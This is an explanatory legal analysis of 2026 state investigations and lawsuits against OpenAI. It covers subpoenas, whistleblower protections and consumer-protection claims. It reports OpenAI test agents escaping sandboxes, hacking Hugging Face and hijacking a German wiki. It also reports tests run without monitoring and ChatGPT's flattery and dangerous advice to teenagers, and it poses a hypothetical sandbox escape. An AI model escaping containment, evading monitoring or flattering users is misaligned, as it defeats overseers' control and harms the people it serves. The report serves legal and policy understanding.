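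The figure of 42 is open to doubt because 42 attorneys general also signed the December 2025 letter to 13 chatbot companies, and a reporter may have confused the two coalitions. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office lists that letter's signatories, who came from 38 states, not including California, the District of Columbia and three territories. However, Bernama notes that the Journal had seen the subpoena itself, and the same group may have stayed together. New York's role is certain and Colorado's is likely. The total of 42 is plausible, but no attorney general has confirmed it in these accounts.

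OpenAI said it intended to "engage constructively" with the states, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). It pointed to its age-prediction system and its ban on advertising aimed at children. The number of documents it has produced since then is not publicly known.

The timing gave the states extra leverage. OpenAI had filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing a few days earlier, and a company selling shares to the public must disclose serious government investigations to investors.

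### Alabama's subpoena

Alabama's subpoena was the first announced state subpoena about the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General Steve Marshall's office signed and mailed it on 20 August 2026, four days before he announced it, and gave OpenAI until 10 a.m. on 14 September to respond. The office is investigating whether OpenAI violated the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and whether the company poses an "ongoing risk of substantial harm" to Alabamians (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

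Several of the subpoena's 16 requests repeat the categories in the August 2026 letter almost word for word. Alabama also added demands that it could not make in a preservation letter. OpenAI must name every employee involved in the break-in or the tests behind it, describe in detail the safety measures it had in place, and produce documents showing what loss anyone suffered. Those documents could matter later, because a state seeking restitution has to show that somebody lost something.

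Alabama's eighth request, the most contentious, asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of "any model testing". The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out that this covers every test, with no date limit. Under *Morton Salt* the state has a fair argument that the names are relevant, since an employee who warned about sandboxes in 2025 could prove that the company knew of the danger, but a complaint about a 2021 language model would prove very little. A judge would probably narrow the request to recent tests of hacking ability. The request may also worry employees who don't want their names in a government file.

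On the day of the announcement, OpenAI said it would share its technical report with "relevant government authorities", according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI published the report two days later, but a public report could not satisfy a subpoena for internal records.

OpenAI had not fully complied by the deadline. Katherine Robertson, Marshall's chief counsel, told CBS News on 16 September that the office had been in contact with the company but "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". She said Alabama would find out what happened, why, and how OpenAI meant to fix it before deciding on further legal action (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). An incomplete response to 16 broad requests two days after the deadline is not evidence of bad faith, because companies often produce documents in stages and three and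 a half weeks was very little time to collect them. Robertson was also the Republican nominee to succeed Marshall, so she had a political reason to sound tough.

### California and the dispute over compliance

Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as "incidents", plural, resulting from OpenAI's operations and models. By then OpenAI was disclosing more cases of agents misbehaving. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that Bonta wanted more details about the security of the company's models and the risks they pose. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry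 at the same time.

California Attorney General Bonta sued 47 days later, accusing OpenAI of having "thwarted" the investigation. He alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the loss-of-control incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered his office's subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and those messages contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents.

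According to Boone, OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office "to share information". He also cited the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July, and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from their instructions. His statement did not cover the redactions or what OpenAI had given the state.

The complaint partly supports OpenAI. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 losses of control but admitted more than 80 to Bonta's office. So OpenAI told the state at least one important thing that it had not told the public, though a total without details of each incident is of limited use to an investigator.

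The redactions are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI may have blacked out the names of companies whose systems its agents had entered, details of unpatched security flaws, or legal advice. There are respectable reasons to withhold each of these. It may also have removed the most damaging facts. The usual way to find out is to ask a judge to read the unredacted copies in private.

Bonta could have petitioned a court to enforce the subpoena but filed a lawsuit instead. The remedies Xinhua lists, such as penalties, restitution and orders to change the company's practices, do not include enforcement of the subpoena. The lawsuit may have been the more practical choice, since it gives the state access to ordinary discovery, in which it can question OpenAI's engineers under oath and ask the judge to penalize the company for incomplete answers. OpenAI can also demand documents and testimony from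 the state, a right it did not have during the investigation.

### Challenges in federal court

A company that distrusts a state's courts may try to block a subpoena by suing the attorney general in federal court, usually for violating its constitutional rights. It then faces the objection that its claim is unripe because the subpoena has not yet harmed it. On this view, a subpoena that only a state judge can enforce does no harm until the attorney general asks a judge to enforce it, and the company can raise all its objections in that proceeding.

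The leading case on this point is *Google v. Hood* (2016). In 2014 Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sent Google a 79-page subpoena about illegal content that people could find through its services. Google sued him in federal court, arguing that he was punishing it for lawful editorial decisions, and won an injunction. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, threw out the injunction because Hood had not gone to court to enforce the subpoena and Google could ignore it in the meantime without penalty.

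The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took a similar view in *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022). Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, had demanded Twitter's content-moderation records after it banned Donald Trump, and Twitter claimed retaliation. The court held that the claim was unripe because Paxton had not tried to enforce the demand. This decision is the bigger obstacle for AI companies, since most of the large American developers are based in California and would prefer to sue there.

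A retaliation claim succeeded in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025). Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, reported in November 2023 that advertisements on X appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. Paxton opened an investigation and demanded the group's internal records. To win a retaliation claim, the target of an investigation must show that it engaged in protected speech and that, because of that speech, the official did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking again. Media Matters had evidence that its reporters had already held back stories because of the investigation. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld an injunction against Paxton, reasoning that the harm had already happened and did not depend on whether he ever enforced the demand.

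In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a nonprofit could challenge a state attorney general's subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state judge to enforce it. The nonprofit, First Choice Women's Resource Centers, is a Christian group in New Jersey that runs pregnancy centers and opposes abortion. In 2023 Matthew Platkin, then the state's attorney general, subpoenaed records that included donors' identities, to see whether the group had misled donors and clients. First Choice sued in federal court, arguing that donors would stop giving if the state could learn their names. The lower courts held that it had to wait for the state courts. The Supreme Court disagreed because the demand for donors' names already burdened the group's freedom of association.

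The decision helps recipients whose speech or membership is at stake, but it did not open every state subpoena to challenge in federal court. OpenAI would struggle to use it against Alabama, which mostly wants technical records of a break-in. Producing server logs doesn't discourage anyone from speaking or joining a group. The request for the names of employees who raised safety concerns is the closest to a demand for a donor list, since it might discourage others from speaking up. But those employees complained to their employer about their work, which is quite different from supporting a cause.

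Retaliation would be no easier to prove. Alabama issued its subpoena a month after OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked another company, and the hack is an obvious reason to investigate. Robertson's interview, which OpenAI's lawyers could cite, does not prove retaliation. In it she dismissed AI executives' calls for regulation as "CYA", slang for covering oneself against blame, but she gave the interview nearly four weeks after signing the subpoena, and contempt for a company's public statements does not prove that they caused the investigation. The Environmental Law Institute, which Florida is investigating over what it teaches judges, would have a much stronger claim.

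Once an attorney general has gone to state court to enforce a subpoena, federal judges often decline to interfere under *Younger* abstention, a doctrine that keeps them out of certain pending state cases. A company that wants a federal judge to hear its objections therefore has a reason to sue before negotiations with the state break down.

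## Protection of employees who report problems

A state can subpoena only the records it knows to ask for, and the company's own staff do the searching. An employee can tell an attorney general that a written warning exists, who wrote it and where to look. Unless employees come forward, a state may learn of an incident very late. For example, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it (Nolan, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

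Insiders shaped the states' case about the Hugging Face incident from the start. In an August 2026 letter, the Iowa Attorney General relied partly on Reuters' unnamed sources, including for a report that OpenAI had run earlier tests with monitoring systems disconnected. Anonymous quotes in a news story can justify an investigation, but a court would normally exclude them as hearsay, so the state still has to find the source or the document the source saw.

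California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the "meaningful risk" that rapid progress will lead to a catastrophic loss of control. This general warning proves little about the July tests. Testimony from two other employees could be much more useful. According to a letter from 20 House Democrats, which Constantin describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), they told executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives allegedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times. If either employee confirmed it under oath, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that nobody saw the danger.

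The eight states that sued over ChatGPT in October also cite whistleblowers as evidence that OpenAI knew its products were dangerous and kept releasing models without enough testing (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

### OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he stood to lose nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press exposed the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. It also released former employees from the promise, unless the company had made the same promise to them.

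In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. They said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. California's legislature took up both complaints the following year.

### Whom and what SB 53 protects

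The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and added a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code. The chapter took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

No court has yet decided how many employees SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Contractors are not covered on any reading. The bill protected them in July 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the legislature had removed them by September. This is a serious gap, because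 AI companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses.

A covered employee may report a violation of the transparency act, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a large developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. The employee may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

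The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
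- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold is high, and it is hard to judge whether a risk meets it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee who expected 49 deaths would fall short, and so might one who expected hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents. A cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count either, however large. An engineer who has found a flaw in a sandbox rarely knows how many people it could hurt, and may keep quiet for fear of guessing wrong. But the law requires only "reasonable cause to believe", so an engineer who makes an honest and sensible mistake should still be protected.

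### How SB 53 works

The law protects covered employees who report a problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix it. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. Employees can use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline.

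A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or adopt a policy or sign a contract that prevents one. An exit agreement like the one OpenAI used to have therefore could not stop a safety researcher from going to the attorney general. The company can still forbid employees to give its confidential information to journalists.

A large frontier developer must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. It must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. The Institute for Law & AI warns that companies will often be able to work out who reported. If only a few people may use the channel, the company has few suspects, and the law doesn't expressly forbid it to try to identify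 the person who reported.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the firing or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. The burden of proof matters because the two sides usually disagree about motive. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody outside the company could prove which account is right. SB 53 might not have helped her anyway, because a chatbot's danger to children is not necessarily a catastrophic risk.

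The employee can also ask for a temporary injunction while the case is pending. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees as well as damages. The civil penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a very small sum for a large frontier developer.

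The attorney general's main role under this chapter is to receive reports. The office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from public records requests. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must also produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed, leaving out anything that could expose an employee.

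SB 53 does not say what California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, should do when an employee reports a danger that breaks no law. He could still investigate, because the state's subpoena statute doesn't require him to allege a violation first. The bill's whistleblower chapter also doesn't expressly give him power to sue over retaliation, although he could try to treat retaliation as an unlawful business practice under the state's consumer-protection law.

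### Other state laws and the federal bill

SB 53 adds to older protections, which in some cases are broader.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Labor Code, section 1107.1) | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency act | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with power to investigate |
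| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees | A violation of state or federal law, or of a local rule | Any government or law enforcement agency, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
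| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former AI employees | AI security flaws, violations of law and substantial and specific dangers | Congress, the Justice Department or a manager |

Section 1102.5 fills part of the gap left by SB 53's narrow definition of "covered employee". For example, it protects a product manager at OpenAI who falls outside that definition but reports that the company has misled the public about its safety framework, because that is a violation of state law. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a case about a bar worker who had complained to the owner about unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court held that a report counts as a disclosure even if the recipient already knows of the violation. This is relevant to AI companies, where managers may well know about a failed test before anyone complains.

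New York's whistleblower law, section 740, gives workers broader protection. It covers reports of a danger even if no law has been broken, and it has no threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so a serious risk to one person may be enough. Workers must generally make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as for an imminent and serious danger. The RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, has no separate whistleblower chapter and leaves the subject to section 740.

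No federal statute specifically protects AI employees who report problems. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, citing restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements at AI companies. MeriTalk lists three Democrats and two other Republicans as cosponsors. Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which listed the bill as still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill and extended it to contractors. The amendment was still a proposal in August, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the best chance for these protections to reach a vote.

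### Reports to outside safety groups

None of California's whistleblower laws clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to a private research group. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were fired. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, one of the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to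 METR was his job. Constantin reports that the researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, withheld judgment on the firings because he did not know what the researchers had shared. But he wrote on X, in remarks quoted by Nolan, that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thinks this limit is probably right. There is a reasonable case for his view, since details of a lab's infrastructure could help hackers, and a private group has no legal duty to keep those details secure.

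OpenAI had invited METR in, so Korbak could argue that briefing METR was part of an internal inquiry. But the statutes protect reports to managers and fellow employees, and METR's staff are neither, so this argument would be difficult to make.

### The whistleblower demand in the August 2026 letter

The August 2026 letter demands that OpenAI ensure no employee suffers "any adverse action" for protected whistleblowing or "for reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". The first part restates existing law. The second goes further than California law because it covers activities that are harmful but neither illegal nor catastrophic, and it doesn't limit who may receive the report. Under the letter's terms, an employee who told METR about a harmful test should be protected, although no California statute provides that protection.

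The demand has no legal force of its own. An attorney general can't create employment rights by writing to a company, and Iowa can't enforce California's Labor Code. Employees in San Francisco have to rely on their own lawsuits or on California's officials. Even if Iowa law applied, it would give them little protection, since the state's main whistleblower statutes cover public employees.

"The Attorney General" in SB 53 almost certainly means California's. SB 53 therefore probably won't protect a safety engineer in San Francisco who tells Iowa's attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. If the engineer reports a violation of law, section 1102.5 probably will apply, because it covers disclosures to a government or law enforcement agency and doesn't expressly require the agency to be Californian.

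The letter may still help an employee who sues later. It put Sam Altman on notice that 15 states regarded OpenAI's staff as potential witnesses, so the company could not easily claim that it had punished someone without realizing they might be one. This could matter for punitive damages, which in California usually depend on what senior managers knew or approved. The letter also told OpenAI to preserve staff complaints about testing, and those records could show who had complained and when. A fired engineer would still need separate evidence, such as an email, that the manager who fired them knew about their report.

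### A containment failure that hurt nobody

Suppose a safety engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco finds that an AI agent has escaped its sandbox and used another company's server for an hour, causing no injuries or damage. The engineer tells a manager, hears nothing for a month, reports the escape to California's attorney general and then loses their job.

The engineer is probably a covered employee. SB 53 protects reports of danger, so the lack of injury doesn't defeat the claim. An escape is also direct evidence that a model can evade its developer's control. But the engineer must also have had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was large enough to meet SB 53's catastrophic threshold, which is harder to show. That belief would be reasonable if the agent had broken through strong defenses and could have reached a hospital network, but a judge might disagree if it had gotten into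 a badly secured hobby website.

Employees are safer reporting a violation of law, but OpenAI's silence about the escape may not be a violation. The transparency act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and most of its definitions of such an incident require actual harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that merely found an open network port would not meet that definition.

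The engineer could point to other violations. OpenAI may have failed to follow its own safety framework, for instance by testing without the monitoring it had promised. Using the other company's server may also have broken state or federal laws against unauthorized computer access. The engineer needs only a reasonable belief that somebody broke the law, even if OpenAI replies that the computer access laws require intent and that nobody meant the agent to escape. With that belief, the engineer would be protected by section 1102.5 for reporting to the manager and to the attorney general. Neither law would protect the engineer for sending the same account to METR or a newspaper.

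OpenAI might say it fired the engineer for copying confidential logs. It would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the engineer even without the report, so the engineer would be wise to take only what the report requires and give it only to the attorney general.

A contractor who did the same work would be much worse off, because both California laws protect only employees. The contractor could argue that they were in fact an employee, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks this might succeed for someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract. California law presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, which helps the contractor's case. An evaluator employed by METR could not make this argument against OpenAI.

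In New York, section 740 would protect an employee or individual contractor who reasonably believed the escape posed a substantial and specific danger to the public. They would not need to estimate casualties. The engineer in this example had already told a manager, so they could go to a public body. In Texas, where SpaceX is based, the same engineer would have very little protection. Texas has no general whistleblower statute for private employees, and its courts mainly recognize claims by employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. An engineer working remotely from Texas for a San Francisco company might still invoke SB 53, but only if California law governs their employment.

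## Lawsuits for deceptive and unfair practices

Between June and October 2026, ten states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under their consumer-protection laws. They allege that the company called ChatGPT safe while knowing of serious dangers, and that it offered a product whose risks ordinary users could not avoid. The states now have to apply laws that legislators wrote to stop dishonest selling to what a chatbot tells a teenager in private and, in some suits, to what AI agents did during an internal test.

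### What the state has to prove

A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) uses the Florida Supreme Court's 2003 definition, which covers any "representation, omission, or practice" likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. An advertisement can therefore be deceptive because of what it leaves out. The test is how an ordinary parent would understand the advertisement, so OpenAI could not avoid liability by showing that its engineers meant something narrower.

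A practice can be unfair even if the company never said anything false. Under the modern test, which many states borrowed from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the practice must cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Florida also invokes an older test, which asks whether the practice goes against settled public policy and is either unethical or seriously harmful to consumers. The older test is easier for the state to meet because the judge doesn't have to weigh harm to some users against the chatbot's usefulness to everyone else.

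Some states can sue over deceptive practices without proving that anyone relied on a false statement. In its deceptive practices count against OpenAI, Florida does not allege that any particular person believed the company. In a separate count for common-law fraud, it alleges that Floridians relied on the company's assurances when they chose to use ChatGPT, and that minors harmed themselves as a result. A private plaintiff suing for fraud must prove both reliance and harm. Under Texas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, consumers who sue over a false statement must show that they relied on it, but the attorney general need not. Iowa's consumer fraud law applies even if the practice misled and harmed nobody.

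Attorneys general have a big advantage over private plaintiffs in cases about chatbots. A family suing over a suicide has to prove that ChatGPT's answers helped cause the death, and OpenAI can point to other causes, such as an existing illness. An attorney general can use the same conversation to show that ChatGPT gave dangerous advice after the company had called it safe, without proving that the advice contributed to the death. The advantage is smaller when a state tries to recover money for injured consumers, because it generally has to prove their losses.

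Civil penalties may also require proof of what the company knew. In Florida, a judge can impose them only for a "willful" violation, which the statute defines as one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. Employees' warnings are therefore valuable evidence for the state.

### The ten suits

Eight states filed lawsuits on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix list the courts. Texas filed nine days later in Collin County, north of Dallas, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

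| State | Filed in 2026 | Court | Defendants | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Highlands County Circuit Court | Five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman | Ten counts: four under the consumer-protection statute and six others, including fraud, negligence and public nuisance |
| Arizona | 14 October | Maricopa County Superior Court | OpenAI | Five consumer-protection claims |
| Arkansas | 14 October | Faulkner County Circuit Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection, children's privacy and common-law claims |
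| Idaho | 14 October | Ada County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| Iowa | 14 October | Polk County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection, with a separate count on testing autonomous agents |
| Kansas | 14 October | Shawnee County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| Montana | 14 October | Lewis and Clark County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection and consumer privacy |
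| Nebraska | 14 October | Buffalo County District Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| West Virginia | 14 October | Mason County Circuit Court | OpenAI | Consumer protection |
| Texas | 23 October | Collin County District Court | Several OpenAI entities and Altman | Two counts: deceptive trade practices and children's online safety |

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, organized her case into five claims, which Zweifel-Keegan treats as a guide to the others. She alleges that OpenAI:

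1. made false statements about ChatGPT's safety, its suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app store ratings;
2. hid its use of flattery and imitated human feeling to make users dependent;
3. unfairly offered a dangerous and addictive product without adequate age checks or testing;
4. unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
5. deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking incidents that resulted.

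The claim about false statements is the most straightforward, because OpenAI's words are on record. The claim about flattery has some support. Florida quotes OpenAI's April 2025 admission that its GPT-4o model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is much weaker evidence, since most people ask a chatbot for things it has no reason to refuse.

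Arkansas and Montana added privacy claims that don't depend on anything OpenAI told the public. Arkansas alleges under its Children's and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act that the company collected minors' personal information for targeted advertising and for other purposes that did not fit the service. Montana alleges under its consumer privacy law that OpenAI collected minors' data and precise locations without consent. It also alleges that the company used "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. Montana's law forbids features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service unless the minor, or a parent if the user is a child, has consented. Montana could win this claim if OpenAI's records show that it built such features and had no consent.

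Florida argues that OpenAI violated the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before certain online services collect data from children under 13, and that the violation was also an unfair practice under the state's consumer-protection statute. Florida's separate claim that OpenAI acted unconscionably looks weak. By the state's own account, unconscionable conduct requires unreasonably one-sided contract terms, but the state mainly complains that the company misled users and left out safety features.

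Texas makes the fewest claims. Besides deception, it alleges that OpenAI broke the Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act by failing to verify parents' identities or give them the tools the act requires. It wants the court to bar minors in Texas from ChatGPT and to block each new model in the state until an independent evaluator approves its release. OpenAI responded that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and favors policies for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*).

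Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton was running for the US Senate when he sued OpenAI. Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, heavily backed Paxton's campaign. OpenAI can fairly raise this in public, but a prosecutor's mixed motives rarely defeat a civil case supported by evidence.

Florida and Texas also sued Altman personally, which Smalley calls unusual. Courts generally hold an executive liable for a company's deception only if he took part in it, or knew of it and had the power to stop it. Florida alleges that Altman personally chose ChatGPT's features. It also alleges that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, after OpenAI moved the launch to the day before a Google release. Florida says the evaluation took one week when it should have taken months. If Altman did overrule his staff,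 that would be strong evidence of carelessness, but to prove deception Florida must also connect him to what the public was told about the testing.

### Laboratory tests as a consumer issue

Arizona's deception claim about insecure test environments is one way to bring the Hugging Face incident under consumer law. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa put OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents in a separate count. This protects the rest of Iowa's case, because a judge who thinks consumer law doesn't cover internal tests can dismiss that count and leave the claims about ChatGPT in place.

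Iowa's statute covers practices connected with the sale or advertising of merchandise, which makes it hard to apply to the July break-in. The victim, Hugging Face, was not buying anything from OpenAI, and the research prototype that took part was not for sale. Iowa has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test. If Iowans could buy access to it, they might have wanted to know that it could break out of a sandbox, and OpenAI's silence about this could be a misleading omission.

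How long OpenAI stayed silent also matters. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a day after connecting the incident to its own agents, so a state would have difficulty arguing that OpenAI hid it. A concealment claim would be stronger if it relied on two other episodes. Other agents had reached the internet in May, and OpenAI reportedly knew about the hijacked German wiki for months before outsiders revealed it.

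### How a safety promise becomes a deception claim

To bring a deception claim over a safety promise, a state needs the company's statement, evidence that the facts were different, and a consumer whom the statement could mislead. The table shows these elements in three examples from the Florida Attorney General's Office. The facts in the middle column are allegations.

| Statement | Contrary fact alleged | Consumer affected |
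|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Researchers posing as teenagers got detailed plans for drug use and self-injury | Parents deciding whether to let a child use it, and teenagers themselves |
| OpenAI: a team working on the control of advanced AI would get 20% of its computing power | The team got 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it | People who chose ChatGPT because they trusted the company's commitment to safety |
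| Altman: GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | ChatGPT has invented court cases and given wrong tax advice | People who use it in place of a professional |

The promise to teenagers is the most useful of these to Florida, which could argue that a parent would take "by default" to mean that the protections work without the parent doing anything. But according to the complaint, parents receive warnings about a child's conversations only if they have linked their account to the child's, and then only in limited situations. The state also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification.

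OpenAI uses a system that predicts whether a user is a minor, and in response it says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Both sides could be right, since predicting a user's age is different from verifying it. The case might then depend on how often the system mistakes minors for adults and what ChatGPT tells those minors, and only OpenAI has most of the data on both.

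Many of Florida's most alarming examples involve people in other places, including Maine and British Columbia. These examples can help show that OpenAI knew of a danger, but to win penalties under its own law, Florida needs evidence about consumers in Florida. Its local cases include an allegation that a student at Florida State University asked ChatGPT about guns and crowds before he killed two people there in 2025. But his victims weren't relying on anything OpenAI had said, so they fit a consumer-protection case less well than a misled parent does.

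### OpenAI's possible defenses

OpenAI can argue that some of these statements were too vague to deceive anyone. Courts call such language puffery and allow it, because reasonable people don't take a boast literally. Altman's line about a pocket full of experts is probably puffery, as is OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission". The 20% pledge is not, because someone can check it against the company's records. The claim about teenagers falls somewhere between, because "safe" is a vague word but a company that uses it in advertising to parents invites them to rely on it.

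ChatGPT also displays a notice that it can make mistakes. This should help OpenAI defend against complaints about wrong tax advice. It helps much less against complaints about self-harm, because a parent would not take a warning about mistakes to mean that the chatbot might help a child plan a suicide. Florida adds that the advertisements carry no such warning. Under federal decisions on deceptive advertising, a disclosure that people see only after signing up may come too late.

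A statement may have been true, or at least sincere, when OpenAI made it. Breaking a promise is not by itself deceptive, and OpenAI could have meant to give its safety team a fifth of its computing power before changing its plans. Florida would need to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or that it kept benefiting from the promise after abandoning it. Budget records and internal messages could settle this. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025 and launched ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, in August 2026. Those changes could persuade a judge that a broad injunction is no longer necessary, but they don't excuse earlier false statements.

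OpenAI could also argue that the statements were not material, meaning that they were unlikely to affect consumers' choices. The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are material, and Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. OpenAI would therefore have trouble showing that a chatbot's safety doesn't matter to parents. It would have a much better case on the computing pledge, since few people choose a chatbot by how much computing power its maker has reserved for safety research. Arizona's and Iowa's claims about testing are vulnerable to the same argument.

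Many ChatGPT users never buy anything. Florida's statute covers offering or providing any service, "whether by sale, rental, or otherwise", and the state argues that free users provide their data in exchange for the service. This reading is persuasive, and without it the statute would leave out most children.

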